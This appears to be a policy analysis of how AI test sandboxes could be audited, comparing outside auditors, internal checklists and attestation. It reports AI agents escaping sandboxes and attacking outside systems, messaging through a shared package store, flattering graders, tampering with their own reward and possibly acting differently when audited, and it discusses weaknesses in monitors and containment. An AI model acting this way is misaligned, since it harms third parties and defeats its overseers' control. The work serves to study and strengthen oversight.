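The auditor learned little from the six failed escape attempts in the Tellmarsh example. By the same formula, a model that could escape in 39% of runs would still fail six times in a row about one time in 20. Even a 1% escape rate would be dangerous, because the 400 planned runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one escape, while six trials would have only a 6% chance of revealing the problem.

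Trial runs are a poor substitute for inspection. Irregular's direct connection was open even in runs where the model ignored it, so one probe could have found it, but it might have taken thousands of runs to show up in a model's behaviour. Trial runs are more useful for finding escape routes that nobody has thought to probe.

### Configuration drift

Even a perfect audit describes an environment only at one moment. Configuration drift often starts with routine maintenance, such as an engineer installing a security update, adding a package, or opening a port to fix a fault and forgetting to close it. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory after July 4 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, so an audit from June would not have covered the rebuilt version.

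Agents can change the environment too. OpenAI's agents turned a package store into a message board, so an agent that started on July 12 entered a different environment from one that started on July 7, even if no engineer had changed a setting. A check before the first run of a batch would miss such a change.

An environment can also become unsafe when only the model changes. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network in which AISI had deliberately planted no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. An auditor who had used Sol for an escape trial would have had little idea what its successors could do, although breaking into a simulated company isn't the same as breaking out of a sandbox. Newer models may also be more willing to act without authorization.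 In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### How often should the audit happen?

#### Before every run

Auditing every run would catch most drift, but human auditors could not keep up with current testing. Irregular, for example, runs thousands of simulations in two or three days. At only 15 minutes per run, auditing 2,000 runs would take 500 hours, or about seven auditors working around the clock for three days.

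The auditor could automate part of the job with a script that probes the outbound connections, looks up the invented names and tests the alarm before each run, then sends the results directly to the auditor. Once written, the script would cost little per run, and it would have caught Irregular's direct connection, provided it ran inside the container. But it can find only the faults it was written to check for. It would not have flagged AISI's decision to allow internet access, and it could miss a change that happened an hour into the run.

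#### Once for each class of environment

An auditor could instead examine one class of environment at a time, where a class is all environments with the same template, network rules, shared services and type of model. The operator would request another audit after any important change. One thorough audit could then cover hundreds of runs, as in the Tellmarsh example.

The main weakness is that environments in the same class can differ. Anthropic's four incidents happened in different exercises and involved three routes to the internet, so an auditor who examined one exercise closely could have missed the others. If one environment in ten has an open connection, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95% requires checking 29.

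The approach also depends on the operator noticing and reporting changes. A new model is at least hard to overlook, and repeating the audit for each one would have led to a review of AISI's internet access.

A new audit may also lead to a long pause. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity only around October 1, after completing the first phase of its security work.

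#### Attestation

Attestation can show whether a run used the software and settings that the auditor checked. When a machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything the machine is loading changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key designed never to leave the chip. The auditor records the fingerprint of the environment that passed, and the laboratory's systems connect the model only to a machine whose fingerprint matches.

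This requires suitable hardware and a way of building environments that produces the same fingerprint every time. Even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so the auditor has to approve each new version. An operator under pressure might delay security updates to avoid seeking approval.

The fingerprint covers only what the chip measures. It might leave out a firewall run by the cloud provider, the contents of a shared package store or a newly registered domain, and it does not cover the engineer on duty. If the chip measures the machine only at the start, it also misses anything an agent changes afterwards. Researchers have also found ways to attack such chips. If the auditor overlooked an open connection, attestation would still confirm in every run that the environment matched the one that had passed.

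Attestation also can't show that the operator has no other, unaudited environment. A laboratory that rents environments from a supplier can deal with this, because the laboratory controls access to the model and can deny it to any machine without an approved fingerprint. When the laboratory runs its own tests, outsiders have to trust that it applies the same rule to itself.

The most practical arrangement is probably to audit each class and execute the auditor's script before every run. Attestation would be most useful with outside suppliers, where the laboratory can't easily see whether someone has changed a setting.

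### False confidence after a pass

Passing an audit can make people less careful. If an auditor had missed the open connection at Irregular and certified the environments, Anthropic would have been even more confident that they were sealed. The operator should therefore keep live monitoring and a way to stop the run, whatever the audit finds.

People may also read a pass as covering more than the auditor tested. AISI's misconfiguration exercise led to repairs, but it mainly tested the separation between users of the research platform, so it was not evidence that AISI's cyber ranges were safe.

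An expert review of an environment's design doesn't guarantee that engineers will build it correctly. The Zero Energy environment took five months to design, build and secure, including threat modelling and an expert review of the security design, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A misconfiguration still gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as attackers with a foothold. Because internet access was off, the mistake affected what the test measured but didn't expose outsiders. Checking what the models could reach from their starting point might have revealed the problem before the first run.

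How reassuring a pass is depends on what share of faults the auditor usually finds. Suppose one in five environments has a serious fault, and the auditor passes every environment where they find none. If the auditor finds 80% of such faults, a passed environment still has about a 5% chance of having one. If the auditor finds only 30%, which may be closer to the truth for unknown software flaws, the chance is about 15%, not much lower than the 20% before the audit.

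These percentages are invented, but an operator could measure an auditor's real success rate by planting known faults in a copy of the environment and counting how many the auditor finds. The faults should include a route through a shared service and a prompt that makes the task impossible, because an auditor who finds only open ports would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026.

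## How does an outside audit compare with an internal checklist?

An operator might object that an outside auditor who misses some faults isn't worth waiting for when its own staff can work through a checklist before every run. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular have all announced tighter internal rules since July. Only some of these rules are strictly checklists, meaning fixed conditions that someone confirms before work starts, but all of them leave most of the checking to the operator.

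### The rules adopted since July

#### Anthropic and its testing partners

Anthropic's August practices come closest to a checklist. They cover the sandbox and task, the wording of the prompt, and monitoring during the run. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them itself.

Partners are supposed to check the sandbox before every evaluation, but Anthropic doesn't name anyone to confirm that they have, so they would normally be checking their own work. Anthropic wants runs to end if they go out of scope, but it sets no consequence for a partner that skips a step. It could presumably cut off that partner's access to the model.

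Some of the most demanding steps are also optional. Anthropic says partners should "ideally" use a second sandbox for the escape test and "ideally" carry it out at length. A partner that made one short attempt in a single sandbox would still comply.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's plan is mostly a redesign. High-risk code written by models must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that regularly test whether the controls work. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

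OpenAI's own security staff and models do the testing. The company calls it "regular" and wants to make it continuous, but sets no interval. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. The committee is independent of the engineers, but it is not a third party because it is part of the foundation's board. CrowdStrike is an outside security company, but its job was to validate key findings about the July incident.

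When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, and plans to define who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

#### AISI

AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On October 1, AISI announced that it had made all three, though it still had work to do. Several of its own teams made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency.

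The monitoring applies while evaluations run. AISI kept its highest-risk tests paused until the changes were in place, even though testing is its purpose. This suggests that an organisation can follow its own rules without an outside enforcer, at least just after an embarrassing incident. The NCSC probably brought expertise that AISI lacked, but if it helped design the new controls, it could not later audit them with full independence.

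#### Irregular

Irregular has published the least. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm says it has fixed the problems but gives few details. It plans to document its set-ups better, deploy tools that can handle the enormous volume of network logs, share information faster, and include models that go beyond their instructions in its threat assessments. The plans include no named checker, timetable or consequence for failure.

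Irregular also promised a white paper, which OpenAI says will share best practices for containment and running cyber evaluations securely. It does not appear to have come out by early December. Even a good paper would only describe what a testing firm should do, so customers would still need evidence that Irregular does it.

Irregular believes that "better implementation of existing safeguards" could prevent most incidents like its own, though perhaps not once models are stronger. If so, a checklist is a sensible remedy for the near future, since checklists are meant to ensure that people carry out steps they already know.

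#### Government guidance

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, published a list for the whole industry. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming work after an incident.

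OpenAI's restart in July shows how hard that second practice can be. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on July 6, about 35 hours before an agent got through. Someone working through a checklist that day could easily have ticked "confirm that the store can't reach the internet", because they would probably have tried the routes that had just been closed.

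### What internal review has found and missed

The best record of internal review comes from Anthropic's training environments, which resemble its test environments but also shape how a model behaves. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to flatter whoever was grading it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

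By spring it also had a growing backlog of flagged environments, and it discovered that several misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid such training, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. These problems led to the month-long freeze on changes in April.

During the freeze, one group of staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Each repaired environment had to pass the new review before it could be used in another training run.

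An outside auditor probably could not have done this. An auditor could have reported, as Anthropic's own staff did, that more than 10% of the environments had faults, but only the company could stop production for a month and assign the people who understood each environment to fix it. An auditor reading a sample of transcripts might also have mistaken the notes to "the reviewer" for a harmless habit.

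The same record contains the best evidence against relying on internal review. Reviewers dismissed valid warnings, and faulty environments stayed in training as a result. Anthropic doesn't say how many valid warnings they dismissed, so readers can't calculate the error rate, and it doesn't explain the mistakes. Overwork is one possible cause, given the backlog, but a second, outside reviewer might have been just as overworked. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

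These mistakes can have serious effects. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that let models cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic suspects that flaws left in its training environments contributed to the summer's incidents, but does not think they were the only cause.

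#### Checking the wrong things

A thorough review can also miss the part that fails. In early April, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal job. Most teams had met them by early summer. The company writes that this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

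By most measures, this internal review was better than an ordinary company would manage. It had money, staff, authority and clear conditions for finishing. But Anthropic was thinking mainly about its own systems, and the open connection was in a supplier's system. Anthropic also usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended.

OpenAI had also "tested and validated" its sandbox before agents broke out of it through unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI doesn't describe the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether they were superficial or were good tests of the containers, which had no direct internet connection. A published account from an independent tester would have helped outsiders judge this, even though the sandbox failed.

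### Evidence from surgery

Doctors have studied checklists on a large scale, but there is no comparable trial of checklists for AI test environments. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, four in richer countries and four in poorer ones. They compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the change with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time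 could explain part of the difference.

Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) reported much smaller reductions in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Using health records from 101 hospitals, they compared 109,341 procedures in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, or a slight rise, but not with anything like the near-halving in the earlier study.

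One explanation is that Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. Another is that staff were not following the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that many teams had probably not carried out the steps in full. This can't be confirmed from the data, which show when a hospital adopted the checklist but not what happened in the operating room.

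#### What carries over

A completed form is weak evidence that someone did the check it records. This applies most to checks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a warning is a false alarm or whether a test needs the internet. It applies less to checks a computer can do. For example, a script that tries to open an outside connection and stores the response can't record a result without running the check, though someone could switch the script off or run it in the wrong place.

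Partial compliance helps less in a test environment than in a hospital. Even in the successful study, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34% before. Each extra patient who gets the right antibiotic on time benefits, even if the next patient doesn't. But if a testing firm seals only 57% of its environments, a single run in one of the others can harm someone outside the firm.

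The largest difference from surgery is how easily anyone can tell whether the checklist works. Complications after surgery are common, so fewer than 8,000 patients were enough to detect a change. Anthropic's first count found about one affected run in 23,500. At that rate, a before-and-after study would need roughly 1.1 million runs in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a halving. The number needed could be higher, because runs of the same exercise tend to go wrong together. A testing firm that adopts a checklist and then has few or no incidents for a year has therefore learned very little about whether the checklist works. Planting faults and seeing whether the checklist catches them would be a better test.

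### The two compared

The entries in this table are judgements based on the incidents and the published rules, not measurements.

| | Internal checklist | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes per run once staff have automated it | Days for a first audit, less for a recheck |
| Cost | Low per run, plus the work of keeping the list current | High per audit, including engineers' time, but one audit can cover many runs |
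| Knowledge of the system | Staff know its history and shortcuts, but may share a false belief about it | The auditor has to learn it, but may question what staff take for granted |
| Coverage of every run | Possible, if the check runs inside each environment | Usually a sample, or one environment of each class |
| Independence | Low; better if a separate internal team does the checking | Higher, but weaker if the operator chooses, pays and restricts the auditor |
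| Power to stop a run | Immediate, if the person on duty has the authority and uses it | None, unless the operator or laboratory has agreed to it |
| Public evidence | Whatever the operator decides to publish | Possibly a signed conclusion, with the details kept confidential |

The checklist has a clear advantage in speed, cost and coverage, which matter most for catching configuration drift.

The operator also has the advantage of being able to stop a run, but may not use it. OpenAI's staff could have ended the ExploitGym run after the June alert and decided not to. An outsider with no stake in the results might have decided differently, but would have needed to be watching at the time, and a pre-run audit doesn't include continuous supervision.

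An outside audit's advantages over an internal checklist are independence and public evidence. A customer or government can learn the rules by reading Anthropic's August practices, but not whether a particular partner followed them at a given time. An auditor's signed conclusion would at least make someone other than the operator answerable for saying whether the partner complied. Its value would still depend on how much the operator let the auditor see.

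It is harder to say which approach benefits more from knowledge of the system. Anthropic's staff knew their own systems well enough to strengthen them in a few months, but the same focus led them to overlook a supplier's systems. An auditor asked to check Anthropic's headquarters would have overlooked the supplier's systems too, so the scope of the review mattered more here than who carried it out.

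#### An internal audit team

A company can get some independence without outside auditors by setting up an internal audit team that reports to the board and doesn't build or run the environments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares teams of employees, teams that share the work with outside specialists, and fully outsourced teams. The first two expose fewer secrets than full outsourcing but raise more doubts about independence. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

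An internal audit team would suit a problem like Anthropic's dismissed warnings. It could reread a random selection of those warnings every week, with full access to the training environments and without sending confidential material outside. Its findings would be less convincing to a company whose systems the model might attack, because the operator would still pay the auditors.

An internal team would be little help to a small testing firm, where everyone may have worked on the same environments. The firm's customers could check the environments instead. A customer laboratory's security staff know nothing about the firm's habits and have a strong reason to find an open connection, though they also want the test finished before the release.

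### The operator checks every run and an outsider audits the checking

The two approaches can be combined. The operator checks every environment before each run, by script where possible, and keeps the results. An outside auditor visits from time to time, reviews the checklist, repeats a random sample of the checks and plants faults to see whether the operator catches them. The auditor also rereads some of the warnings that staff dismissed. Financial auditors similarly test a company's own controls on payments instead of approving every payment.

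The strongest argument for combining an internal checklist with an outside audit is that the operator can inspect thousands of runs, which an outsider can't do in a few days, while the outsider can vouch for the operator's diligence more convincingly than the operator can. A checklist alone may become box-ticking, as Leape suspected in Ontario, and an audit alone goes out of date. An operator that knows someone will repeat its checks has a reason to keep doing them properly after the embarrassment of the summer has faded.

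It is also affordable, because the auditor needs to check only a sample of the records. Suppose the testing firm in the Tellmarsh example recorded the connection check as done in all 400 runs but had skipped it in 20. An auditor who compared 50 randomly chosen records with the machines' own logs would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If the firm had skipped only one check, the chance would be 12.5%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal repeated skipping but will probably miss a single lapse. The operator's own check has to prevent single lapses, so the script should not start the model if any result is missing or wrong.

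This works only if the logs are trustworthy. An auditor who receives only a spreadsheet from the operator is in the same position as Ontario's health ministry reading its hospitals' compliance reports. This is another reason for the script to send its results straight to the auditor.

An outside auditor who checks only whether staff followed the internal checklist will miss anything the checklist omits. For that reason, AISI's intended internet access and OpenAI's containers could both have passed such an audit in July.

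An auditor can reduce this problem by first attacking the environment without consulting the checklist, then comparing the findings with it. Anything the auditor finds that isn't on the list becomes a new item. But that amounts to a full audit, with most of the cost and delay that the combination was supposed to avoid. The sensible compromise is to pay for a full audit when the operator introduces a new class of environment or a much more capable model, and to audit only the staff's checking between those times.

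## Who checks test environments from outside today, and how independent are they?

There appears to be no published case of an independent body auditing an AI test environment before a run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI have explained how models went out of bounds in their tests, and none mentions such an audit. A confidential audit is possible. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who show outsiders non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. But an operator whose environment had passed an outside audit would probably have mentioned it when explaining what went wrong.

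Outsiders investigate incidents and review companies' written arguments about risk. In September, the heads of several AI companies backed placing evaluators inside laboratories.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research published the most detailed outside work on any of the 2026 incidents, a 91-page analysis of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked for the analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

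On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had just proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. Most concern which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. METR could therefore describe how agents had used Artifactory, but did not assess whether the rebuilt store was safe.

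The investigators' conclusions depended on how long they stayed. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts for the last visit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by Jackson and Ford, wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. A pre-run auditor with a fixed two-day appointment could be misled in the same way if the operator chose which machines and logs to show.

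The investigators could not use the unreleased model behind most of the attack. This limit looks less suspicious than the others because OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

#### How independent was the investigation?

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

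A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the investigation "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", pointing out that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could decline to invite the same people next time.

The comment goes too far, because a company with full control would hardly have let the investigators publish that about 700 of its agents had attacked another company, or describe the limits on their own work. But the worry about future invitations is justified. METR writes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has said that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer this kind of access.

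METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would remove some of the limits METR faced at OpenAI, but investigations would still begin after something had gone wrong.

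### METR's reviews of Anthropic and AISI

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before the summer, but it was checking arguments about models rather than test environments. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

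Two months earlier, an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's machine during a test at Irregular. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed, so METR could not have taken the break-in into account. This is a serious weakness of reviewing an operator's written account, and a pre-run audit based mainly on reading documents would share it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, about the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic planned to revise its text in response, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. An environment auditor could do the same, so that readers would know which faults it had found before the operator fixed them.

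Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed after the incidents, covers transcripts and staff, so it mainly concerns past runs. It has already been useful in one way, because preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic's staff to look at the records again and find the January break-in.

METR's planned review of AISI is less advanced, at least in public. In August, UK AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. By late October, AISI had published its own study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on a public software project, but its list of posts included no METR review. AISI had by then resumed most of its testing. METR uses parts of AISI's sandboxing toolkit, so it would start a review with some knowledge of AISI's environments. That would save time, but METR might also share some of AISI's assumptions about what the toolkit can contain.

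### The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI

The closest thing to an outside check before a run is probably the help that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave AISI with its infrastructure before October. AISI had not yet restarted its riskiest tests. AISI writes that the two organisations worked together to strengthen AISI's security and improve how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

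AISI describes the NCSC's role as support, not an audit, and outsiders have no NCSC report to help them judge AISI's new controls. The two bodies are part of the same government, although the NCSC belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to the science and technology department. The NCSC has no commercial reason to go easy on AISI, but another incident would embarrass both organisations.

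### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that a slowdown in development was real. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

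More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier company to let embedded evaluators examine its models, serious incidents, and training, operational and safeguard practices. Test infrastructure would fit under operational practices, but the letter doesn't mention it.

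An embedded evaluator could be very useful for a pre-run audit, because someone who already has access to the building and systems could probe a sandbox on the morning of a test and then watch the run. But the arrangement would also have to cover suppliers such as Irregular.

#### Doubts about embedding

Working inside a company can make an evaluator less willing to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A visiting auditor who spends a week on an environment is less exposed to this risk, but has less time to find out which engineers know about its undocumented shortcuts.

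Chiodo and Edwards also object to redaction. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but never to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. The rule would be especially hard to apply in an environment audit, because almost every serious finding is security-sensitive.

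The letter, published the day after Krywko's article, contains a partial answer. Its signatories would let companies redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. A time limit would work well for an environment audit because the operator could hide a weakness until it was repaired, then let the auditor describe it.

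Even generous access may produce little evidence. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes this point. Chiodo similarly says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. The letter's signatories ask for candid one-to-one conversations with staff as well as access to systems. At OpenAI, METR had both more than a million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers, who explained how OpenAI had put the data together.

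Models may also behave differently when an auditor is present. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. This would not affect most of an environment audit, since whether a network connection is open does not depend on who tests it. It could affect the escape trial, because a model that suspects an audit might not try its best ideas.

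### What each arrangement covers

| Arrangement | Does it cover test infrastructure? | Before or after the run? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | No, apart from how agents used it | After |
| METR's March and May reviews of Anthropic | No: they assess arguments about models | After the tests they rely on |
| METR's agreement with Anthropic | Perhaps, through interviews with staff | After |
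| METR's planned review of AISI | Undecided in August | After the incident |
| NCSC support for AISI | Yes, as advice | Before testing resumed |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly, if their terms include it | Before, during or after |
| Apollo Research's planned training-run assessments | Training environments; test environments only if they share infrastructure | During or after training |

The last row describes a service that Apollo Research plans to offer. Its assessors would study how a company trained a model, including the environments and rewards it used and how staff responded to warning signs. Such a review could uncover broken training tasks like those Anthropic found in the spring. It could also have exposed the messages that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory in May, because OpenAI's training runs and evaluations both used that store.

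### The standards on offer

There is no published standard that outside auditors can use to pass or fail a test environment. Existing assessment standards mostly cover how thorough an assessment is and how the assessor and the company should treat each other.

#### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the organisation.

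| Level | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a wider view of the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

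The levels apply to audits of companies, but the same idea applies to environments. In the Tellmarsh example, an auditor who accepted the firm's claim that its package mirror was internal would have given low assurance. Requesting an obscure package and seeing it arrive from the internet gave much higher assurance. To match level 4, the auditor would have to establish that the firm had not prepared one environment for inspection and used another for the test.

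*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a "methodology review", in which outsiders study an evaluation's design without rerunning it. The Forum concedes that this can't catch mistakes in implementation or problems that appear only during testing. Irregular's open connection was such a problem, because Anthropic believed the environment was designed to be sealed. The Forum also describes replication, in which outsiders repeat important tests. Replication is more likely to expose mistakes, but repeating a dangerous test means running the model again, so the environment needs checking first.

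#### Terms for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum letter's conditions for outside evaluations rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. They also forbid payment that depends on the findings, and protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits. The letter recommends AEF-1, a set of standard terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to standardise such conditions, and links to early adoption by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

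Irregular would probably fail the condition on other business with the laboratory if it audited an environment for one that also buys its simulations. METR's work at OpenAI met only some of the conditions. METR took no fee and could describe the terms of its engagement, but it lacked the direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure that a senior employee doing the same job would presumably have had.

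Apollo Research has its own rules on conflicts of interest. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. These rules deal well with an employee who owns shares, but they don't address Apollo's own need to be invited back by the companies it evaluates.

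OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations calls for a record of the exact set-up. This record would help an investigator reconstruct an environment later, but it can still omit an open connection that nobody knows about.

A badly chosen standard could make matters worse by giving companies an easy test to pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A rule that required an audit of the sandbox but not of the services it shares could fail in the same way.

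### Who pays, and who picks the auditor?

In most industries, the organisation that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose the client. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial there, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required certain plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The trial covered 473 plants. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

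- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the emissions again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when in fact 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The treated plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

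Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the treatment group. This suggests that they knew how to measure emissions and that the incentives caused the difference. But the trial can't show how much each change contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

#### Does this apply to AI?

The most important similarity is that someone else can repeat the measurement. If an auditor reports that a sandbox has no route to the internet, a second person can run the same probes. A judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is very low" is harder to check this way, because two honest experts may disagree.

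Gujarat's auditors were very different, though. They were commercial firms, and many apparently reported false numbers to keep their clients. There is no evidence that METR or Apollo Research has done anything similar. METR does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, but it still felt pressure to preserve its relationship with them. A central fund would therefore solve only part of the problem. Assigning auditors at random would help with the rest, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by choosing a more lenient auditor.

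The trial also took place under a regulator that could punish polluters, which is probably one reason plants cut their emissions when the readings became accurate. An AI laboratory might face no penalty for ignoring an accurate but unfavorable report on its sandbox.

Several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend resemble the treatment in Gujarat. They want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a mandatory waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

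AISI is funded by the government and doesn't charge the laboratories, but it relies on their goodwill for access to unreleased models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. If AISI also audited the laboratories' test environments, this dependence might make it hesitate to publish a damaging result. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

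### How many people could do this?

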